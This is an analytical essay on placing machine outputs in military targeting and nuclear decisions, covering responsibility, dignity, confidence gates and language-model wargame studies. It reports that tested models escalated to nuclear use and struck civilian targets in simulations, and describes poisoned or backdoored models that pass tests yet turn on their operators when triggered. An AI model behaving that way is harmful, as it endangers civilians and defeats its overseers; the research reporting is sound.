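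The cut-off can reasonably be defended as a way to send hard cases to more senior officers, rather than as a measure of what the law allows. But it also means that the software's estimate determines how many people consider a case. If the ceiling for munitions carriers is three deaths and the software estimates two for the truck, the colonel can decide alone. If it had estimated four, a general would have reviewed the case. This happens without anyone judging whether two deaths are acceptable for this particular truck, which may not be carrying munitions at all.

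In her later article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), Dorsey warns that over-reliance on computational models could normalise civilian harm. She treats proportionality as a last safeguard, which matters only once commanders have taken all feasible precautions and still expect some harm. If the staff see a casualty figure too early, they may ask whether two deaths are tolerable before anyone has asked whether the truck could be hit a mile down the road. They should therefore see the figure only after they have listed ways to avoid the harm, or the software should give a figure for each option: artillery now, the drone in eight minutes, or either weapon once the truck has left the farm.

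Dorsey's case is weaker where she describes algorithmic systems as deterministic and unable to cope with uncertainty. The ICRC more accurately describes machine learning as working with probabilities. Claims about what software can't do also tend to become outdated. The argument from duty would hold even if a program weighed proportionality better than most commanders, because the program still couldn't owe the duty.

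### Answering for a strike

According to the argument from responsibility, people can properly be blamed only for what they could have understood and changed. Some arrangements of human and machine leave the approving officer unable to do either, but armed forces will name an approving officer even then. On this view, outputs therefore shouldn't reach that officer at a point, or in a form, that makes it impossible to understand and change the decision.

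In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She found that responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. She called this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

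Suppose the colonel reads a one-page summary of the truck and approves the strike after two minutes, and the truck turns out to have been carrying onions. Investigators find the colonel's signature on the approval. They may never examine the decisions of the engineer who set the threshold for linking calls to vehicles, or of the official who bought the system, and the same threshold is then used for the next strike. Elish studied accidents and their coverage, not military justice, so the research gives a reason to expect this outcome but doesn't document a case of it.

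She also distrusts the phrase "human in the loop". According to University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, she objects that the phrase implies human judgement can always override the automation, when control has in fact spread across many people and components. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) reports that philosophers have converged on a similar view, that "mere" control is too little when people supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond them.

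Other writers fear that nobody will be held responsible at all. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn that using AI for value judgements could separate legal from moral responsibility, and that autonomous weapons create a "moral buffer" between people and the harm. Both fears could come true in the same case, if a court convicted a colonel who felt, with some justification, like a bystander. Institutions can also stay silent. The US bombing of a school at Minab in Iran killed at least 157 people, and the Pentagon had issued no official statement on it four and a half months later, when Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) wrote about it in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*.

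The danger at entry points is that outputs arrive merged. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC describes systems that combine several analyses, each of which once involved a person, into one output, so the user decides only whether to trust the system. Under the responsibility argument, the detection, link and casualty estimate could reach the colonel separately, even late in the cycle, if there were time to question each, but a merged recommendation could not enter at the moment of approval.

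An armed force could also avoid that prohibition by making someone other than the colonel answerable. If the general who fielded the system understood its errors, could have withdrawn it and would face the inquiry, the colonel would no longer take unfair blame for its failures. The merged recommendation might still be a bad idea for other reasons.

The principle about blame should also be read modestly. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos couldn't look through the snipers' scopes, so he didn't fully understand the evidence,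 but he had good grounds for relying on his men, and few people would say he was wrong to answer for the order. A colonel might have comparable grounds for relying on software after seeing how often it fails on farm roads like this one. Responsibility requires that kind of knowledge, but every officer doesn't have to understand the mathematics.

### Deliberation and practice

The dignity argument would hold even if machines made no mistakes. On this view, a person must consider the reasons for and against killing someone. Software computes a score and doesn't consider reasons in this sense. Letting software alone decide that the truck's driver will die therefore wrongs him, even if he is a lawful target and a careful officer would have made the same decision.

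How far this limits outputs depends on what the officer has to deliberate about. One version requires only that a person make the last decision before the weapon's release. Software could then do everything up to and including the nomination, and only an autonomous strike would be ruled out. A stricter version requires someone to have thought about this particular driver, rather than a category called "munitions carrier". Software could then find the truck and report the phone call, but a person would have to decide whether to nominate the driver, since that is when he first becomes a candidate for death.

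The stricter version of the dignity argument condemns much of ordinary warfare, since a gun crew shelling a map square doesn't deliberate about anyone in it. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that the dilemmas aren't wholly new and that much of the ethical anxiety is misplaced, because long-range artillery, strategic bombing and standoff weapons had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that distance and selection are different things. Artillery moved the gunner further away, but a person still chose where to aim, and a nomination tool takes over part of that choice. This answer works best for lists of named people and less well for trucks, since nobody on either side of the argument would normally have considered the driver as an individual.

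Another concern is that officers who get answers from a tool will practice weighing strikes less and lose the skill, which Dorsey calls deskilling. The tool will eventually be jammed, broken or wrong, and the officers will have to judge without it. Dorsey also traces the effects of deskilling to phase 6, where staffs should compare the harm they expected with the harm they caused. Officers who can no longer make that comparison will repeat their errors in the next strike.

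Her evidence comes partly from medicine, where a study found that doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. Spotting a growth on a screen is more like detecting a truck than deciding whether two deaths are excessive, so the finding applies better to analysts than to commanders. Software could also improve people's skills by giving them more practice, if it brings a staff thirty cases a week instead of three and they still weigh each one properly.

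The argument about preserving skill concerns how often people do the whole job unaided, so it doesn't determine where outputs should enter. An armed force could allow outputs at every step four days a week and at none on the fifth, or hold regular exercises with the software switched off. Either approach could address the concern better than banning machine nominations but never having officers work through decisions themselves.

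### What the person is there for

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that vague policy wording hides this kind of divergence. Her article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as summarised by PRIO (2025), criticises proposals that call for "meaningful human control" without distinguishing the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. Purpose comes first because it determines where in the process to put people and what information they need.

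She distinguishes five purposes. The most familiar is safety, for which the person's position should depend on evidence. If trials showed that analysts catch false links between calls and vehicles but approve finished nominations with little scrutiny, safety would be a reason to move people from approval to fusion. If people at some step added more errors than they removed, safety would be a reason to remove them from that step.

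Responsibility, safety and dignity can each require a person at a different step, or a different display at the same step. Responsibility leaves more freedom about where to place the person. Even an arbitrary assignment can work if it is clear who answers for the decision, though that person needs enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about the output. A user who is there for safety may need a simpler description of the usual ways the system fails. On most accounts, dignity requires a person to take the final step before someone is killed, whether or not that person improves accuracy.

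Davidovic's other two purposes are consent and institutional stability. Consent is relevant to parole hearings, where the person affected can challenge an algorithm's score, but it hardly applies to a driver who doesn't know that anyone is watching. Institutional stability is an uncomfortable purpose because the appearance of control may be enough to keep public trust. A promise that a human approves every strike might maintain that trust without reducing mistakes, so it is worth asking governments that make the promise which purpose they have in mind.

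Naming the purpose of human involvement clears up some disputes about entry points. An officer who wants analysts at fusion and a lawyer who wants a commander at approval may disagree only because they are worried about different things. Naming the purpose doesn't settle how to divide scarce time, because an experienced officer who spends an hour on approvals can't spend the same hour checking links. Davidovic has since taken a stricter position on AI agents, arguing in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) that they make human judgement ineffectual at the steps where they take over initiative and interpretation.

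### A machine that objects

The history of war gives plenty of reason to doubt the assumption so far that the person is the safeguard and the machine is the danger. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers acting on faulty intelligence, with no software proposing targets, entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai and killed between 175 and 500 people, mostly old men, women and children. The killing would have been worse if Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, hadn't landed several times to help the villagers and confront Lieutenant William Calley, who commanded the soldiers.

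War on the Rocks' *Military AI* asks whether a drone could do what Thompson did. This "Thompson drone" would recognise unarmed civilians and tell the troops below about them by text or synthetic voice. It was not possible when the article appeared in May 2025, but the authors considered it increasingly plausible. The article distinguishes three roles. A tool carries out a narrow task. A coach can advise soldiers on which goals should come first, but they can ignore it. An enforcer makes them comply, for instance by threatening to shoot.

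The case for such machines is strong. People kill civilians out of rage, fear and exhaustion, which don't affect software, and out of ignorance, which software can sometimes correct. Every argument for human judgement assumes a person who is deliberating, and the soldiers at My Lai weren't. If an output could interrupt an unlawful killing, a rule that withheld it until people had finished judging would lead to deaths, even though the rule was meant to be humane. On this view, machine outputs should enter more often and closer to the decision to fire.

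Ramos takes the same view of honest mistakes. He thinks a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in Afghanistan, but he still opposes letting the machine "make the call". His argument covers only close-range ground combat, where a figure in a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude.

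The case is much stronger for warnings than for nominations. A warning gives soldiers a reason to hold fire, and if it is false, they usually lose time or a target. A false nomination starts a process that ends in an attack unless somebody stops it. Evidence for the broader claim that decision support makes armed forces more law-abiding is mixed at best. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts that promise with reports from Gaza suggesting that such systems can worsen unlawful harm in some circumstances.

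Warning troops about civilians also has dangers. A false warning can get soldiers killed if the supposed civilian is armed. Troops who are used to the drone's warnings may take the absence of one as permission to fire, so failing to detect a child can in effect nominate that child as a target. The same software labels people as civilians or combatants, so an army that buys it for warnings has most of what it needs to produce a target list.

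My Lai is also an awkward example for a machine that only advises, because Calley didn't lack information. Thompson told him that the people appeared to be civilians, and Calley told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to get the villagers out and ordered his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers. In the article's terms, coaching had failed and he became an enforcer. A drone with the authority to do the same would be an armed machine deciding when to fire on its own side, and every objection to autonomous killing would apply to it.

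War on the Rocks also describes a drone that records a commander's decision to disregard its warning and reports the decision to a higher headquarters. Soldiers could still ignore the warning, but someone outside the company would know. If the report arrived while the killing was still going on, that person could order them to stop.

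## What strategic reasons are given, and why is nuclear launch the strictest case?

Commanders may have strategic reasons, apart from law and ethics, to keep machine outputs out of some decisions. Misreading an enemy can lose battles, and striking the wrong people can lose allies. Strategists have drawn on both risks to argue about where human judgement matters most, and have added two more arguments, one about the economics of prediction and one about deception. All four face serious objections. The arguments matter most in a nuclear crisis, where the American rule covers earlier stages of the decision cycle than the rules for conventional targeting do.

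### Reading an unfamiliar situation

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) starts from Boyd's view that orienting is the most important step in the OODA loop. How people orient affects what they notice next and which choices occur to them, so a mistake there undermines every later step.

Johnson thinks machines are prone to such mistakes because machine learning infers patterns from past examples. That works for satellite navigation and logistics, where the future mostly resembles the past, but in war an opponent reacts, breaks the rules and looks for something nobody has tried. People can infer the best explanation from a few odd facts and notice when their first interpretation isn't working. Software trained on a fixed set of data is much less able to do either.

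Suppose the enemy in the truck example has started moving its wounded on flatbeds because ambulances draw fire. The software correctly detects the truck and links it to the right phone call, but it wrongly infers that "the load" means rockets, and no earlier case would have taught it otherwise. A sergeant who has heard about the ambulances might guess that the truck is carrying wounded.

Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, warns that software that both directs sensors and analyses their data may keep confirming the picture it started with. An expert he interviewed observed that armed forces point their sensors according to what they have already analysed, and analyse what they already believe they need to know. Raska also describes a "digital fog of war", in which staff can no longer tell what is happening because several AI systems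 of varying reliability have each reinterpreted events.

These arguments support admitting outputs that report what a sensor picked up, but holding back outputs that interpret it until analysts have formed a view. Johnson himself wouldn't rely on such a neat boundary, because he expects tactical decisions to have strategic effects. He therefore doubts that restricting automation at the tactical level would contain its consequences.

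One objection is that software has changed since 2022, when Johnson wrote about static algorithms built for narrow tasks. Language models now produce detailed accounts of what an opponent believes and intends, which looks a lot like orienting. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three such models play rival leaders in nuclear crises and forecast each other's moves. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale whose top value was 1,000.

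The same games also give Johnson's argument some support. When a deadline approached, GPT-5.2 abandoned its usual restraint, and its opponents failed to predict the change. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats might be hiding a real strike, then forecast only another threat. Payne points out that human leaders make this mistake too. Johnson concedes that intuition has its own biases and blind spots. His claim that people handle unfamiliar situations better than software is plausible, but it rests on theory, since he offers no test of officers against software in the same situation.

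### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that as software makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement both become more valuable. Their argument holds even if the software works well. When one good becomes cheaper, people want more of the goods that go with it, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. Goldfarb and Lindsay define prediction as using available information to fill in what is missing, and judgement as deciding what matters and by how much. Software can give the colonel a 0.58 probability that the truck is carrying rockets, but somebody has to decide whether 0.58 is enough. The more predictions an army uses, the more often it faces such questions.

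On this reasoning, whether to automate a task depends on the quality of the data and the clarity of the aims, rather than on the task's place in the cycle. Goldfarb and Lindsay would automate decisions where the data are good and people agree on what they want, such as routine resupply. Where the data are good but the aims are disputed, they favour people and machines working together. Where the data are poor but the aims are clear, the risk is premature automation, because the task looks easier than it is. Where the data are poor and the aims are disputed, they would leave the decision to people.

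Johnson doubts that armies can keep prediction and judgement apart. Tired officers under pressure hand over more of their thinking than they meant to, commanders press intelligence staffs for convenient answers, and governments that fear falling behind a rival automate later stages of the decision cycle. Choosing what to predict is also a judgement. People who build a tool to find "munitions carriers" rather than "vehicles worth following" have already settled part of the colonel's question. Johnson cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that selecting what decision-makers see, without disclosing what was left out, is a form of power over them.

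Judgement can also become more valuable without armies supplying more of it. If prediction costs a tenth as much, an army may produce ten times as many target nominations but employ the same number of officers to judge them. Each strike would then get less judgement. The economic argument is therefore at least as good a reason to train more officers as to delay the machine's output.

### An enemy who feeds the machine

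An enemy may know how an army's software works. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes several ways to exploit that knowledge. An enemy could corrupt a model's training data, causing subtle errors that are hard to find afterwards. It could feed the system false sensor readings during operations. It could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but works against its operators when a particular trigger appears, for instance by targeting allied troops. Researchers have observed such failures in experiments, but the memo gives no example from a war.

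False data do more damage when many later steps depend on them. Suppose the enemy learns that a flatbed truck and a phone call about a "load" will make the truck appear on the colonel's screen as a munitions carrier. It can park a truck of onions beside a house full of refugees and make the call. The truck is detected accurately, and the nomination, ranking and choice of weapon are all done competently, but they rest on the false premise that the truck carries munitions. Raska expects attackers to target the orientation phase, where false information can misdirect strikes, cause unintended escalation or confuse machines that take instructions from other machines.

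But enemies can fool people too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, fake radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais. A program that compares radar, heat and radio signals might expose an inflatable tank that would deceive someone looking at a photograph. On this view, the danger is relying on a single chain of evidence, whether people or machines assembled it.

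Software does change the scale of the problem, because a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every identical copy, on every front, until someone notices, whereas two intelligence officers may disagree. A sensible precaution is to keep one source outside the system, such as a patrol that looks at the truck or a linguist who listens to the call without seeing the software's interpretation. This works even if the machine's output enters early, as long as somebody consults the outside source before the strike.

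### Allies and credibility

Summers argues in War on the Rocks (October 2026) that Western alliances have lasted partly because their members believed law and democratic scrutiny restrained their use of force. A lawful strike can still damage that belief. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should.

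Summers gives the example of an enemy commander in a crowded district. Intelligence has identified him, and the expected civilian harm is within the legal limit. But his compound is close to a site of great cultural importance, and he is in touch with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. When he prepares to leave for an unknown destination, somebody has to weigh the chance of killing him against the near-certain collapse of the talks. Software that checks only legality would approve the strike. It would probably also lack the relevant facts, because few governments would put a secret back channel into a targeting database.

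One reply is that adversaries will set the pace regardless. Summers accepts that democracies must match their rivals' capabilities, but argues that they would be foolish to give up restraint, an advantage their rivals lack. A harder objection to answer is that allies object to wrongful strikes whether a person or a machine nominated the target. If a staff with software hits fewer wrong targets than a staff without it, the legitimacy argument favours letting the software into the decision earlier. Summers partly accepts this, proposing that AI continuously test targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. That would require governments to trust the technology more than they currently want to.

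Mistakes can be harder to explain when a machine contributed to them. When US forces hit the wrong target in Kabul in 2021, reviewers could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If software nominates a target and nobody can trace how, the government can apologise to its allies but can't tell them what went wrong or why it won't happen again. This is a good reason to require records of how the software produced an output, at whatever step the output enters the decision.

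### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Later experiments have used newer models and looked more closely at what triggers escalation.

Payne ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose among 30 options described in words, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side was told it was an accident. The table gives the share of each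 model's games in which that model reached a given level of escalation.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it but reached it twice, when the accident rule escalated choices that were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves worked badly as threats, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

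The effect of deadlines is the most worrying result for anyone thinking of using such a model in a headquarters. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A staff could test a model without a deadline, find it cautious, and get very different advice in a real crisis, which nearly always has one. The size of the effect is uncertain because Payne couldn't fully separate the deadlines from the scenarios that contained them. The prompts also cast one of the leaders as risk-tolerant and unpredictable, which must account for some of the recklessness.

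*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) looked at targets instead. It used 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each for the older models GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, with up to three actions per country per turn. LLaMA struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. LLaMA averaged 3.47 such strikes per run, a small share of the 252 possible actions. Across all three models, the expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

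Half of the 30 options on Drinkall's menu were strikes, and he acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures are rough averages from a few historical attacks, useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths. No competent staff would include a refugee camp in a list of options. The rise over time is more informative than the totals, because the menu was the same on every turn.

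In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues reported a much larger test with a simpler format. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the wording and the country being advised, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose actual use in less than 2 per cent. Nuclear choices averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the two countries' real doctrines.

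The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asks once sees a confident recommendation and no sign that the next run would have differed. But consistent answers were not necessarily cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

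Nuclear use looks rare in this benchmark but common in Payne's games, partly because a game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons. But even a 2 per cent chance on each of 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, would lead to nuclear use in only 28 per cent of games if the turns were independent. The rates in Payne's games were 64 to 86 per cent. Differences between the models can't explain all of this gap, because GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. Another plausible reason is that a model in a long game has an opponent, a record of broken promises and a losing position to recover from, while a model answering a single question has none of these.

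None of these experiments shows what a real staff would do. The models played the leader alone, with no lawyer, ally or sceptical deputy present, and no one whose own family was within range. Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Drinkall had human answers for comparison, so their results can't establish that models are more aggressive than officers. A military system with its own instructions and documents may also behave differently from the same model tested without them. Most importantly, the experiments don't measure whether people would follow a model's recommendations. They do give staffs a reason to test for instability and deadline effects before letting a model propose actions in a crisis.

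### The rules for nuclear launch

A nuclear crisis makes most of the earlier arguments stronger. The situation is unfamiliar almost by definition, and Johnson points out that developers would have to train software on simulations because they lack real data. An enemy also has a strong incentive to deceive, and nobody can correct a mistaken launch in the next round of the cycle.

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a joint commitment in very similar wording earlier that year. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the narrower principle that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear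 weapons.

Congress wrote its own version into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle that executing a president's decision requires positive human action. It covers execution but leaves out the word "informing". That omission matters because a posture review is one administration's policy, which a later president can replace without asking Congress. As of August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will control decisions to use these weapons.

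The word "informing" in the 2022 review covers the steps before a president decides. Satellites detect heat from a possible launch, software classifies it and calculates where the missile is going, and officers judge whether the warning is real. A president who must respond before the missiles land has minutes to decide and can't check any of this personally. If a government promised only human control over the decision, software could do everything up to the president's telephone call. The 2022 wording would not allow that, because it requires a person in the loop at every critical step leading to the call. How much this requires depends on which steps count as critical, and the review doesn't list them.

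Some strategists see an advantage in automating nuclear launch. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggests that a nuclear threat may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because the leader has less room to back down. This might strengthen deterrence as long as the system never makes a mistake. If it does, the same limit on backing down prevents anyone from stopping the launch.

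### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow, was supposed to report the warning to his superiors, but he told them that the system had malfunctioned. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed an attack. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

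Petrov received only a warning from the system, although Johnson describes him as overriding a launch directive. Leaders several levels above him would have made any decision to launch. The case therefore better illustrates why "informing" matters. If Petrov had passed the warning on, a human would still have decided whether to launch, as the Biden–Xi statement requires, but with a false report and only a few minutes to decide.

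This case is weak evidence that people reliably catch such errors. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system unusually well, and he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Another officer might have followed the procedure. A program that withheld the alarm until radar confirmed it would also have stopped it, so the case supports using independent sensors as well as human judgement. Petrov's other reason for doubting the alarm is harder to automate, because someone would have had to specify in advance what an unconvincing attack looks like.

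Petrov also formed his judgement after the alarm sounded. A person can't judge before the machine does at that step, because nobody in a bunker near Moscow can see a missile leaving its silo in North America without one. Even under the 2022 wording, machine outputs enter a nuclear decision at the first step, and the protection comes from the people and separate sensors between that output and the president.

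## What designs have been proposed for placing machine outputs?

In Petrov's bunker, a satellite system gave the warning, an officer judged it, and a separate radar network could contradict it. That arrangement set the point at which a person reviewed the machine's output and what could stop it from being passed on. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for targeting and planning. These proposals differ mainly in whether people do their own thinking alongside the software, before it runs, or well in advance, when they write its instructions.

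### Outputs that inform but don't recommend

The simplest design limits software to certain stages of the decision. Software may detect objects, link reports and estimate effects, but it may not nominate a target, rank targets or suggest a weapon. In terms of the four stages of automation, information acquisition and information analysis may be automated, but people must handle decision selection. For the truck, the software would show the vehicle, the phone call and the link between them. An analyst would decide whether to open a target folder, and the staff would rank the truck and choose a weapon themselves. The software can't start a nomination, so nothing happens unless a person acts.

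CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends "circumscribing the use of AI in decision-making to preserve human judgment", and a stage limit is one way to do that. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, divides decision support into descriptive uses, which collect and present data, predictive uses, which find patterns and estimate what is likely to happen, and prescriptive uses, which advise on courses of action. A stage limit clearly allows descriptive uses and forbids prescriptive ones, but predictive uses are harder to classify. "This truck carries rockets, 0.8" recommends nothing, yet any officer who reads it can see that it invites a strike. A ban on recommendations would allow that inference, although it did more to bring about the strike than the ranking or the choice of artillery.

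A stricter version would also hold back the software's inferences about what an object is for or what somebody intends. For example, the analyst would hear a phone call without the software's interpretation of it. This would defeat much of the software's purpose, which is to find patterns in more data than analysts can read.

Scholars disagree about where informing ends and recommending begins. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, place "recommendation generation" in the lowest of their five levels of autonomy, alongside gathering data. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, point out that a system that only draws a shared picture of the battlefield still influences commanders, as does everything else they read. They are right that no display is neutral. A list sorted by score, for example, is a ranking even if it isn't labelled as one. A rule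 that limits machine outputs to certain stages of a decision therefore also needs rules for displays, such as listing vehicles by time of detection. Experiments can test whether people actually decide differently when they get information instead of a recommendation.

### Confidence gates

Unlike a stage limit, which treats a sharp image of a tank and a blurred one alike, a confidence gate sends an output to a person for checking only when the machine's confidence score falls below a set level. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out a version at the US Army War College for a war in which an army might face thousands of targets a day. If analysts have to re-inspect every detection, a queue builds up, and targets may move or fire before anyone gets to them. In an invented example, checking 2,000 detections at two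 minutes each would take analysts about 67 hours. A gate that let four in five through unchecked would cut that to about 13 hours.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. The commander sets a risk tolerance on a dial. It might be low in a city full of civilians and high when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.
2. Software detects a possible target and attaches a confidence score.
3. A controller combines the score with the dial setting and assigns the target to maximum, moderate or minimum human involvement.
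4. Under maximum involvement, a person verifies the output of every stage before the target moves on. Under minimum involvement, software does everything up to authorisation, including choosing the weapon and checking the risk to civilians and friendly forces. Under moderate involvement, software carries on unless its confidence or the risk assessment misses a strict threshold, and then a person inspects the output.
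5. A targeting officer, or another leader in the staff section that coordinates fire, decides whether to authorise the strike. Software never takes this step.

Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the drone films another flatbed the next morning. The software detects a truck at 0.93, so nobody checks the detection. It then identifies the truck as a rocket carrier at 0.84, so the controller sends the case to an analyst. If the analyst rejects the identification, the process stops. If the analyst confirms it, the case moves on to weapon selection, and an officer still has to authorise the strike.

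Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller that sets the level of human involvement using fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. They avoid relying on a single fixed threshold because one set too high gives analysts too much to review, one set too low lets errors through, and scores of 0.89 and 0.91 hardly differ. In their example, a risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. Four rules then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If those rules call for minimum (0), moderate (0.5), moderate (0.5) and maximum (1) involvement, the average is 0.5, which means moderate involvement. An average below 0.25 would mean minimum involvement and one above 0.75 maximum, so the calculation still ends with hard cut-offs, but a small change in one score no longer switches a whole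 rule on or off.

Turning up the dial reduces checking without making the software more accurate, and a commander is most likely to turn it up in a desperate fight, perhaps at night against camouflaged vehicles. Turning it up may still be the right choice, since delay can kill troops. The gate also can't catch what the software missed, because an undetected object has no score. To find missed targets, Lowrance and colleagues would have analysts spot-check images without cues from the software.

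They accept fewer earlier checks partly because an officer always makes the final decision. Bode argues that placing a person only at the end of the process creates just the appearance of control. Under minimum involvement, the officer receives a detection, an identification, a choice of weapon and a risk estimate, none of which anyone has examined. Lowrance and colleagues suggest letting several officers at different headquarters authorise strikes, so that the last step doesn't become a bottleneck. This would allow more time for each case, but the officers would also need the underlying images and the training to question them.

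### When is a score of 0.93 reliable?

A commander who sets the gate at 0.90 means to accept at most about one error in every ten unchecked outputs. The gate keeps errors to that rate only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 93 of every 100 outputs marked 0.93 are right. If 1,000 outputs with that score pass the gate, about 70 are wrong when the scores are calibrated, but 250 are wrong if only 75 in every 100 are right, and the screen looks the same in both cases. Scores can also be too low, and analysts then spend hours checking correct detections.

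The usual way of producing a score doesn't guarantee calibration. The neural network first gives each possible label a raw score. A function called softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total, which gives numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Lowrance and colleagues treat these numbers as probabilities, but the numbers depend on the scale of the raw scores. If the raw scores are 4 for "truck", 1 for "trailer" and 0.5 for "haystack", softmax gives "truck" 0.93. Doubling all the raw scores would raise that to 0.997, and halving them would lower it to 0.72. The software would choose the same label each time and be right equally often, but the truck would pass the gate at 0.93 or 0.997 and go to an analyst at 0.72. Engineers can correct the scale by comparing scores with cases whose true label they know.

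Those known cases have to resemble the ones the classifier will be used on in war. Lowrance and colleagues warn about a classifier trained on summer images of exposed targets and then used in winter on half-hidden ones. Scores that were well calibrated in summer could then be badly wrong. Checking the scores also takes many cases. With 100 outputs scored 0.93, chance alone can move the number of correct ones by about five in either direction. With 1,000, the uncertainty shrinks to less than two percentage points, but somebody has to establish what each object really was, including some that a shell has already hit.

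Softmax scores must also add up to 1 across the labels used in training, so a kind of vehicle missing from the training data may still get a high score for the wrong label. Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" among the typical traits of these systems.

Even with perfectly calibrated scores, a gate that checks each output separately can pass a chain that is unreliable as a whole, as the first truck's combined 0.58 showed. Three successive outputs at 0.90 would each pass, although their combined figure is about 0.73. A gate on the combined figure would stop the case. Lowrance and colleagues leave experiments with their controller to future work, so the argument for it rests on design reasoning and an analogy with driver-assistance systems, which return control to the driver when their confidence scores fall.

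### People first, software second

Even with a stage limit or a gate, the analyst usually sees the software's version of events first. Annett and Giordano warn that machines rank, frame and narrow information before people engage with it, and write that early deployments in intelligence and surveillance have already shown this.

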